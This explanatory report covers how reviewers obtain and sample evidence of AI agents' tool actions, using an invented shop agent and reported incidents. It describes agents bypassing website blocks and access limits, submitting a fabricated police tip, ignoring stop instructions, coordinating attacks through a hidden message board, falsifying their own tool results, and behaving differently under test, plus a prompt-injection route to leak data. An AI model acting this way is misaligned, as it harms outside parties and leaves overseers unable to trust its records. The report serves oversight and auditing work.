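# Tool-Action Samples: Evidence That an AI Agent Can Cause Effects Beyond Its Text

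## From model text to an effect in the world

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model's output can, through other software, change a customer record, move money, alter a server's settings or send someone a message. Auditors, regulators, incident investigators and other reviewers ask for evidence of such changes. One form of evidence is the tool-action sample, a set of recorded agent actions, with supporting records, that a reviewer receives from the people who build or run the agent. To read a sample, reviewers need some knowledge of how the agent works, because its log mixes actions that happened with actions that the model only described or requested.

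### The parts of an agent

A language model takes text as input and produces more text, so it cannot send a payment or edit a file by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, ordinary code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. This request, known as a tool call, contains the name of a function, such as "issue refund", and the details that function needs. The surrounding software, called the harness (some authors write "scaffold"), passes text to the model, executes or refuses its tool calls, and returns the results. The agent's operator usually runs the code that executes tool calls, but Anthropic runs it on its own servers for a few tools, including web search.

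An agent consists of a model and its harness. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for public comment from the US standards institute, similarly defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. NIST limited its questions to agents whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". This report uses "effect" in nearly the same sense, to mean a change outside the model's text, such as an altered record, a payment, a changed setting or a delivered message. NIST's wording excludes an agent's own notes and memory files, and most reviewers will want to exclude them too.

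An agent is a model together with its harness, so a sample describes one model in one harness. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, ran five models through 656 test cases, each model in two harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met every condition of a case 63.0% of the time in DeepSeek's own harness and 57.5% of the time in a shared one. GLM-5.2 did better in the shared harness than in the other one, at 41.0% against 37.7%. These gaps are a few percentage points, but a harness that blocked all refunds would make a much larger difference to what the same model could do to a shop's bank balance.

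The transcript is the harness's record of one run. It contains the instructions, the model's text, the tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the outside system when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

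### A shop's support agent

Consider an online shop whose support agent answers customers in a chat window. The shop is invented, and so are its customers, its order numbers and its amounts. The agent has four tools:

- `read_order` returns an order's contents, price, delivery address and payment reference;
- `issue_refund` pays money back to the customer;
- `change_address` alters the delivery address on an order;
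- `send_email` sends a message from the shop's account.

The shop runs the harness on its own servers, rents the model from an outside company and takes payments through a payment firm. The payment firm is invented too, but it works the way Stripe, a real payments company, describes in its documentation.

### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the €40 back. The harness sends the model the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a description of each tool's name, purpose and inputs. The model does not see the code behind the tools. It first outputs a call to `read_order`. The harness runs the call and returns the order as text. The order text lists the lamp at €40, the order total as €110 and no refunds so far.

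The model then produces a sentence, "I'll refund the €40 for the lamp", and a structured call:

```json
{
  "id": "call_07",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "2093", "amount": 4000, "currency": "eur" }
}
```

The layout follows Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The identifier lets the harness match the result to the request later, the name selects the tool, and the input holds the details, including the amount in cents. Nothing outside the model's text has changed yet, so the €40 has not moved. The sentence expresses an intention, and the call is text in a fixed format that the harness has not yet acted on.

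The harness checks permissions before it runs the call. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists the checks that current agent frameworks use at this point: lists of allowed tools, tests of whether the inputs have the right form, and prompts that ask a person to approve. In the invented shop, refunds of up to €50 go through automatically and larger ones need a staff member's approval. If the staff member turned down a request for €400, the harness would return a refusal to the model as the result of the call. The transcript would then contain a complete, well-formed refund call even though no refund was made.

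The €40 call passes, and the harness executes it. The shop's code looks up the payment for order 2093 and uses the shop's secret key to send a request to the payment firm. In Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the equivalent request for a partial refund consists of that key, the payment's identifier and an amount. The request doesn't need to show that a model was involved, so to the payment firm the refund looks like any other from the shop.

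The payment firm can still reject the request, for instance if the shop asks to refund more than the customer paid. In this case it accepts, and the first effect is a new refund in another company's system. The firm's response contains an identifier, the amount and a status. Stripe's *The Refund object* lists five possible statuses (pending, requires action, succeeded, failed and canceled) and includes a field for the balance transaction, which is the ledger entry for the change in the shop's balance.

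When that ledger entry appears, €40 has left the shop's balance. Stripe estimates that the money reaches the customer's bank account about 5 to 10 business days after the refund begins, depending on the bank. It may never arrive, for example if the customer has closed the account and the bank returns the money to Stripe. The return can take up to 30 days, and another ledger entry then reverses the original one.

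Finally, the harness passes the payment firm's response to the model as text, and the model writes the closing message "Your €40 refund is on its way." In this run the message is true, but the model could have written the same words after a refusal or without making any call. The table lists the stages a refund can reach and what exists at each one. The section on collecting records covers which records establish each stage.

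| How far the refund got | Effect |
|---|---|
| The model's text promises a refund, with no call | None |
| The call waits for approval | None |
| The harness refuses the call | None |
| The payment firm rejects the request | None |
| No reply arrives before the time limit | Unknown until someone checks with the payment firm |
| The payment firm accepts, status pending | A refund exists at the payment firm; the money may not have moved |
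| The ledger entry appears | €40 has left the shop's balance |
| The customer's bank credits the refund | €40 has reached the customer |

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, distinguish what happened from what the caller knows about it. A payment either happened or did not, but the calling software may record it as confirmed, failed or unknown. Suppose the payment firm creates the refund but its reply is lost. The harness times out and reports an error, and the model makes the same call again. The customer now receives €80 for a €40 lamp, and the firm's refund limit does not catch the mistake because the order came to €110.

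An error flag in a transcript does not prove that a tool call had no effect, because the call may have failed after the receiving system acted. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool mark its result as an error with a true-or-false flag. According to *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026), this flag cannot distinguish a malformed request, which did nothing, from an operation that was partly completed.

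### Four kinds of action

Reviewers ask about tool calls in general, and specifically about system changes, transactions and external messages. The last three are effects that the agent produces by making tool calls. In the shop, `change_address` produces a system change, `issue_refund` a transaction and `send_email` an external message. `read_order` is a tool call that produces none of these effects.

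One call can have several effects. If a shop has switched on refund emails and the customer's address is on file, Stripe emails the customer about the refund. A single `issue_refund` call then both moves money and sends a message, even though the agent never used its email tool. A reviewer who counts calls will therefore get a different total from one who counts effects.

The agent's reply in the chat window is a borderline case. Chen and colleagues class it as an external effect because it makes information visible outside the system, which is sensible for someone tracing a leak. For a reviewer who wants evidence of what an agent can do beyond writing, the reply counts as text, though it would count as an effect if the agent sent the same words by email.

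Agents use tools that change things much more than they used to. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that directly modify something. Modifying tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool, so the figures are better evidence of a trend than of the amount of use. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, drove the growth. Most modifying tools serve medium-stakes work like file editing, but Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

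### Grading tools by what they can do

A reviewer with limited time needs a way to tell tools apart before looking at individual calls. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, sort tools into four grades. They tested models in simulated settings that included an online shop, and their grades fit the support agent directly.

| Grade | Meaning | In the shop |
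|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs and touches no stored data | None of the four tools; a delivery-time estimate would qualify |
| Read | Looks at stored data and changes nothing | `read_order` |
| Write | Changes data in a way that someone can correct later | `change_address` |
| Destructive | Does something nobody can take back: deletes data, reaches people or moves money | `issue_refund`, `send_email` |

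"Destructive" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech, because Kovalenko and Redchych classify actions by their consequences. Sending an email deletes nothing, but it can count as destructive because its recipients have read it. MCP has similar labels, which a tool's supplier can use to mark it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside parties. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains on the project's blog that "destructive" in MCP is the opposite of "additive", so a supplier could fairly label an email tool non-destructive. Reviewers who receive a list of graded tools should ask which meaning the supplier used.

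They should also treat the grade as the supplier's claim. Under the MCP specification, all these labels are hints that client software should not trust unless it trusts the source, because a supplier can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. A tool with no labels is assumed by default to modify things, possibly destructively. Even honest labels are imprecise. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry and found the labels common but too coarse to show, for example, whether an effect had occurred.

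A call's grade can change with circumstances. The shop can correct a changed address until the parcel leaves the warehouse, but after that the lamp is on its way to the wrong street. General-purpose tools are even harder to grade. A tool that runs any command on a computer can list a folder or erase it, so the reviewer has to grade each call individually.

A separate property is whether a call is idempotent, meaning it is safe to repeat because running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Setting the same delivery address twice is harmless, but sending the same email twice is not, nor is repeating a partial refund because the first reply was lost. Kovalenko and Redchych cite work by Li (2026) in which leading agents mistakenly repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the outcome of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

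Reads sit low on the scale but still belong in a sample, because they move information even though they change nothing. When `read_order` returns a customer's name and home address, the harness puts them into its next request to the model, and in the invented shop that request goes to an outside company. The data can also end up in later actions. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage by reading application logs that contain a secret access key, summarising them and drafting a notice to the on-call team's chat channel. Each call is reasonable, but together they can publish the key.

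An attacker can cause the same thing on purpose. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send messages out the "lethal trifecta" for agents. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions planted in a web page or an email, so a planted instruction can lead the model to read private data and send it away. The shop's agent has all three parts, since it can read order records, receives messages from strangers and can send email. A customer message could instruct it to look up someone else's order and email the details. The agent would need only `read_order` and `send_email` to do this, and a reviewer who saw the harmful email but not the read would struggle to make sense of it.

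Reads also help show whether an agent had any basis for a later action. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that refunds one charge after looking up a different one. The refund may be due, the amount may match and the payment may go through, but the agent had established nothing about the charge it refunded. The payment firm's ledger would contain the same entry if the agent had looked up the right charge.

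## Who asks for samples and what they want to learn

A ledger entry cannot show whether an agent had grounds for a refund, and the documents a company hands over most readily show even less. The owner of the invented shop could give a reviewer the list of four tools, the rule that a staff member must approve refunds above €50, and a chat in which the agent describes its own limits. From these, the reviewer could not tell what the agent has done or could do.

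A tool list contains the functions that the operator gave the model, but a general-purpose tool such as "fetch web page" can do much more than its name suggests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on outside websites in ways that nobody had planned. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* recounts one of these cases. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, then used them to query the map's server directly.

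Written rules have a similar weakness. In another of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted several times anyway because it expected one more confirmation page. The agent's own account is even weaker evidence, since a model can report a refund that never happened.

### Two effects that came to light late

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, an AI agent was researching how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It used a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, where researchers normally get aggregate figures. The portal blocked some of its requests. On 18 June the agent got around the blocks and opened files that were not public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*,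 OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, but what it wrote is not public.

The Australian government did not notice the Medicare access. OpenAI began a wide review of its models' behaviour after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. TechRadar reports that the review uncovered the access on 11 August, and that OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for vulnerability reports on 10 September. The government therefore learned of the access 84 days after it happened, because OpenAI took 54 days to find it and another 30 to report it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that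 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better.

More details emerged after the announcement. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles at first described the agent's contact with three other Australian sites as "entirely normal" and said it involved only public information. OpenAI later reported that agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration information and survey statistics. It also reported that a model had sent crafted queries to a New South Wales fire-history service and inferred database details that were not meant to be public. TechRadar's *OpenAI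 sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* describes both incidents and quotes the original notice, in which OpenAI offered to "provide supporting evidence as available". That left the Australians to work out what evidence to ask for.

The second case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send tips about unsolved killings in Philadelphia. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information about the case and recalled someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank.

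The tip went into the website's records with a spam flag and never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center, where staff would have vetted it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police had not known about it until then, but found it in their own tip records once they knew what to look for (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Associated Press). Anthropic took 72 days to detect the submission and another 9 to notify the police.

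Philadelphia had a record of the effect the whole time but no reason to read it, because the tip had been flagged as spam. The flag also kept investigators from following a false lead. Affected organisations often seem to miss such effects. In the incidents disclosed that July, Claude models had entered organisations' systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that none of those organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic notified them. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to the fact that no outsider has complained about an agent.

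Operators have to search their transcripts to find such actions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

### Five questions

People who ask for "evidence of what the agent does" may want any of five things. The table lists the sample needed for each and the answer for the police tip. A receiving-side record is kept by the system or person the agent acted on, such as the tip website's database.

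| Question | Sample that answers it | The police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent act at all? | One confirmed action, which may be staged | Yes, it could submit forms on live websites |
| Did it act here? | The transcript of that run and the matching receiving-side record | Yes, and the police hold the tip |
| How often does it act this way? | A random sample from a complete list of actions, or many repeats of one task | One tip cannot show this |
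| Was the action authorised? | The action with the instructions, permissions and approvals in force at the time | The instructions did not forbid forms; the police had not invited invented tips |
| Did harm follow? | Records from the affected party for the period after the action | Little: no investigator received it |

One genuine example is enough to show that an agent can do something. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different prompt or a longer run might have succeeded. If the shop wants to show that its agent cannot pay out more than €50 on its own, a reviewer should inspect the approval check in the harness and try to get past it. This would give better evidence than a hundred chats in which the agent declined.

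A dispute over a particular event calls for the records of that event. If a customer claims that his €40 refund never arrived, the reviewer needs the agent run that handled his request and the payment firm's record of his order. A random sample of the month's refunds would almost certainly not include his.

Frequency is the hardest of the five to establish because it requires knowing what to count. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts gives a tiny rate with little meaning, since a useful rate would count only the runs in which a model had some route to the internet. The search may also have missed incidents. Another approach is to repeat the same task. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese trade report, Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. This gives a rate for the test task, which may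 differ from the rate among real customers.

Authorisation depends on at least two parties: the operator who instructs the agent and the owner of the system it acts on. The cases in Anthropic's post show that an agent can lack authorisation from either one. Haiku 4.5 broke the operator's rule when it submitted forms after instructions to stop short. Several Claude models also broke an operator's restriction when they used free link-shortening services to get around length limits in Anthropic's own fetch tools. On the Medicare portal, the refusals came from the system's owner.

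The police tip is harder to classify. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model had instructions not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but that nothing explicitly barred it from submitting forms. There was no technical barrier either, since anyone can use a tip form. The problem is that the tip was made up. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was producing example content and did not appear to be trying to deceive anyone, though the company said further analysis might change its view. That may well be right about why the model acted, but it doesn't show that the police had agreed to receive made-up tips.

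A case involving a state agency's data is even harder to judge. The agency charges for access to its database, but its public dashboard gives every visitor a token, and Mythos 5 used one of those tokens to query the database without paying. An engineer might call that open access, but the agency might call it evasion. To decide, a reviewer needs the agency's terms of use and the model's instructions as well as the tool call.

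Whether an action caused harm is a separate question from whether it was authorised, and much of the public dispute over both incidents came from confusing the two. Marles called the impact of the Medicare access "relatively minor", while Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both can be right, because Marles was talking about consequences and Albanese mainly about permission and delay. Anthropic said its newly disclosed cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police agreed that the impact was limited but credited their own safeguards, which they said did not make it less serious that an AI system had presented invented information as a witness's. The distinction matters when judging the agent, because the same action on a site without a spam filter could have sent detectives after a person who did not exist. A later section describes how to test whether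 an action caused a given harm.

### Bug-bounty staff

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that might not count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. Its rules set different standards of proof for different agent actions.

The strictest standard applies to hijacking, in which text planted by an attacker tricks someone else's agent into a harmful action or into leaking the user's sensitive information. OpenAI requires the attack to work "reliably", meaning the behavior "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time." OpenAI also accepts reports that one of its agents performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website "at scale". For any other potentially harmful action, a report must indicate "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its content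 rules, are out of scope, as are general content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting the model to use rude language.

Of the five questions, the 50% rule addresses frequency, but only under conditions the researcher controls. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a message to the invented shop, and the agent emails out another customer's order in 6 of 10 attempts. That passes the threshold, but it doesn't show how often the shop receives such messages, and 10 attempts are too few to be sure of the rate. An attack that works 40% of the time would still succeed at least 5 times in more than a third of 10-attempt trials. OpenAI's announcement sets no minimum number of attempts, so a careful researcher would report the number of attempts along with the number of successes.

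The threshold also excludes attacks that rarely succeed, which still matter to operators. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts falls far below 50%, but an attacker can easily send a thousand messages. A bounty needs some cut-off so that its staff can check reports in reasonable time, and half is a practical choice, but it doesn't mark the line between safe and unsafe. Accidents such as the police tip involve no attacker, and at OpenAI a report of one would have to meet the test of "plausible and material harm". A single well-documented action might be enough, since the rule for this category doesn't specify a rate.

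### Auditors, insurers and outside investigators

An auditor usually wants to know whether a control worked throughout a period. At the shop, the control is that a staff member approves refunds above €50. The auditor needs a list of every refund above that amount in the year, a sample drawn from the list, and an approval for each sampled refund that names the staff member and is timed before the payment. Approvals the owner remembers would show only that the process exists. The auditor should also check that the list is complete and look for refunds that the agent split into two payments of €45.

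An insurer wants to know how often losses occur and how big they are. If the shop's agent made 12,000 refunds a year, and a random sample suggested that 1% of them were wrong by €45 on average, the expected loss would be 12,000 × 0.01 × €45, or €5,400 a year. These figures are invented. The insurer will also want to see the largest refund the harness would allow and how quickly staff could switch the agent off, because one faulty instruction can lead the agent to make the same mistake in every conversation until someone notices.

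Investigators start with samples from an incident and then look more widely. After its July disclosures, Anthropic agreed to give METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide-ranging access that includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can also talk to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The wider access is sensible because investigators need ordinary runs, as well as transcripts of the known incidents, to judge whether the models' behaviour was unusual. Anthropic's own investigation named two recurring problems, a tendency to disregard evidence that the model was on the real internet and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task. Investigators need the wider set of runs to learn how far either problem extends.

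### Regulators and the law

Governments have been asking for disclosure faster than legislatures have been making it a legal duty. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic's post, Trump administration officials said they were requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a new US government unit that oversees AI development and safety. Joe Gabriel Simonson, director of public affairs at the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called the process "not optional". This demand comes from the executive branch and is not a statute, and Simonson's post did not define an incident or give a deadline in days.

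State laws are more precise but cover less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. California's definition mainly covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, along with models that deceive their developer in ways that raise that risk. On the public facts, neither the police tip nor the Medicare access seems to meet that definition. Older laws are also hard to apply. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give false reports to law enforcement, but as Geo News points out, the law refers to "a person".

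The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring tool-action samples, because it requires some companies to keep records that a reviewer could draw samples from. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that refunds lamps would not normally qualify, so these articles would not require the invented shop to log anything.

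These logging duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. Until the duties apply, a reviewer who wants logs from a hiring agent in Europe has to rely on a contract or other law.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights,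 or serious harm to property or the environment. The short deadline makes it important for companies to keep transcripts before an incident occurs.

The European Commission oversees providers of general-purpose models, which include the companies behind most agents. Article 55 requires providers whose models carry systemic risk under the Act to track, document and report serious incidents. Article 91 allows the Commission to request documentation and information from any provider of general-purpose models, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient. Since August 2026, it has also been able to enforce these rules with fines. A request under Article 91 could cover samples of tool actions, provided the Commission states its legal basis, its purpose and what information it needs. If an official asks only for "examples of agent behaviour", the company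 will probably choose the most favourable ones.

### Cost and staged demonstrations

Small firms have reason to complain about these requests. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip, even though it could scan 481 million transcripts. A shop with five employees has no team for such a search, and it may not control the relevant records, because the model company holds some and the payment firm holds others. Someone also has to remove customers' names and addresses from every transcript before an outsider reads it. If reviewers ask every business for everything, large companies will comply, but small ones will stop using agents or stop keeping logs.

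People can ask for fewer samples if they base the request on the question they want to answer. To show that the shop's agent can issue refunds, the owner needs to run only one, using a test account at the payment firm. Checking a customer's complaint requires one transcript and one payment record. Only questions about how often something happens require a complete list. The payment firm already keeps a list of refunds, and a few dozen cases from it could give a rough estimate. The shop does need to save its transcripts with an identifier that matches the payment firm's records, since nobody can reconstruct that link a year later. This adds some work, but not much if the developer builds it in at the start.

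Staged demonstrations are a more serious worry, because the supplier chooses the customer, the wording and the moment, and can run the demonstration twenty times and submit the best recording. The agent may also behave differently because the situation looks like a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable production situations. In each case, an agent on a long task met something like a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond.

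Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models had lower success rates in tests than in production. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of what the test was for. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

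These results come from a company's own research blog, and they depend on how well the researchers matched test cases to production ones. If they hold up, a supplier could improve a demonstration a good deal by mentioning its purpose in the instructions, without changing the model. A reviewer who accepts a staged run should therefore ask for the agent's full instructions and for every attempt, including the ones that went badly. Staged runs can also make an agent look worse than it is, so honest suppliers have a reason to offer production records as well.

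OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly treats tests of the company's own models as proxies and uses observations from training and deployment as additional evidence. It also reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so tests remain useful for comparing models even when the absolute rates they produce are inaccurate.

Staged tests can also affect outsiders, as both the Medicare access and the police tip happened while a company was testing or training its models. A reviewer who asks for a live demonstration on real websites is asking for more effects on people who have not agreed to them. Anthropic has turned off internet access in its internal tests until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That protects outsiders, but it makes the tests less realistic, so they are a poorer guide to what an agent would do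 with a connection. Reviewers can avoid this trade-off by using records of past actions, but they are then limited to what the operator kept.

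## Drawing the sample

Records of past actions pile up quickly, even at a small shop. In one quarter, the invented shop's agent made 48,000 tool calls: 40,000 order look-ups, 5,000 emails, 2,400 refunds and 600 address changes. These counts and all the shop's results below are invented. A reviewer with a few days could read about 300 of the calls along with their transcripts. The conclusions the reviewer can draw about the other 47,700 depend on choices made before the reading starts.

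### The list to draw from

Every random sample comes from a list, which statisticians call the sampling frame. An action missing from the list cannot appear in the sample, however large the sample is. The reviewer therefore has to find out how the operator compiled the list and test whether it is complete.

The shop's saved transcripts should contain every refund call, including those that the harness refused. The payment firm's records contain every refund that went through, including those that staff issued by hand. To test the transcripts, the reviewer can draw perhaps 50 refunds from the payment firm's records and look for the transcript behind each one. If a refund has no transcript and no staff member issued it, the shop's transcripts are incomplete. Drawing from the transcripts and checking the payment firm's records shows whether the recorded refunds happened, but it cannot reveal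 a transcript that the shop never saved.

Investigators ran a test of this kind on records from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the investigation on OpenAI's premises. The agents had coordinated the attack through a message board they improvised inside OpenAI's storage for software packages. This left two separate records of the same events, the messages on the board and the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

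OpenAI first shared about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, for a total of about 285. It had found them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To see how much this set covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 attack messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

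The investigators had warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions from data without understanding how it was constructed. OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and shared 1,196 transcripts. This time the selection rule was much simpler and took in every transcript from the relevant tests between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's address. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped, the total came to about 1,300.

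The investigators drew another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact tool call that wrote them and six more to an agent, and found no author for the last one. METR concluded that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that they captured a bit over 90% of the activity. A true share slightly below 95% could also produce 99 matches out of 100, so this test alone does not quite support the estimate of well over 95%. Coverage had still risen from under a third to nearly all of the activity.

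The investigators learned only after receiving the wider set that some agents had successfully falsified tool results in their own transcripts. Reviewers should ask an operator for both the list of runs and the rule that produced it. A rule such as "every run that touched this system" is much easier to check than a search for signs of a problem the operator already understands.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet when it should not have been able to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.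 In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set with internet access that the search had missed.

That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system, changed account settings and read one person's personal information. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April, and a larger sample from the same 141,006 runs would not have corrected that date.

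### Calls, runs and tasks

The reviewer also has to decide whether one item in the sample is a call, a run or a task. A run is everything the agent does in one session, and a task is what someone wanted done, which can take several runs. If the agent splits a €90 refund into two payments of €45, a reviewer who samples calls will see two permitted refunds, while one who samples tasks will see a €90 refund that no staff member approved.

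Counting actions instead of runs can change a headline number considerably. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. The share of runs with such an action was therefore 8%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 runs gives about 16%, which overstates that share because some runs included more than one action.

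Even 10 may overstate how many separate things went wrong. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the researchers traced the actions to "a few connected behaviors". Anthropic's totals also depend on whether one counts incidents or runs. Its four incidents span seven runs because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them.

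The best unit is the one the reviewer's question is about. An insurer who wants to know the cost of wrong refunds should count refunds. A regulator who wants to know how many customers the agent harmed should count customers or conversations. The reviewer should also write down the definition of a fault before reading any transcripts, since it is tempting to change it after seeing awkward cases.

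Drawing whole runs and reading every call in them is often easier than drawing scattered calls, because the reviewer needs the surrounding transcript anyway. But calls in the same run tend to be right or wrong together. If the agent has looked up the wrong order, its refund and its email will probably both be wrong. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of calls by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of calls per run and *r* measures how alike those calls are, from 0 (no more alike than calls from different runs) to 1 (identical). If the reviewer reads 100 runs with three calls each and *r* is 0.5, the 300 calls give only as much information as 300 ÷ 2, or 150, independent calls.

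### The period

A sample describes the agent as it was during the period it covers. If the shop switched to a new model halfway through the quarter, an error rate for the whole quarter would describe neither model. The reviewer should ask for the dates of any changes to the model, the instructions or the harness, and draw separate samples from before and after each major change.

Who picks the dates also matters. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising its systems after 13 July. Both were out of scope. Some limit was reasonable for an investigation with six days on site, and METR stated it plainly. But the findings cannot show whether the behaviour belonged to a longer pattern, a question METR lists among those it did not cover.

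At the shop, the reviewer should choose the period after it has ended, because an owner who knows in advance that someone will sample the second week of March can have staff watch the agent closely that week. The reviewer can choose only a period for which the shop still has transcripts. If the shop deletes them after 30 days, a review of the quarter can cover only the last month.

### Curated examples and random draws

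One verified example proves that an action is possible, so a curated sample (one picked for a purpose) is enough to show that the shop's agent can email a customer's address to a stranger. It cannot show how often this happens, because whoever picked the examples decided how many to include.

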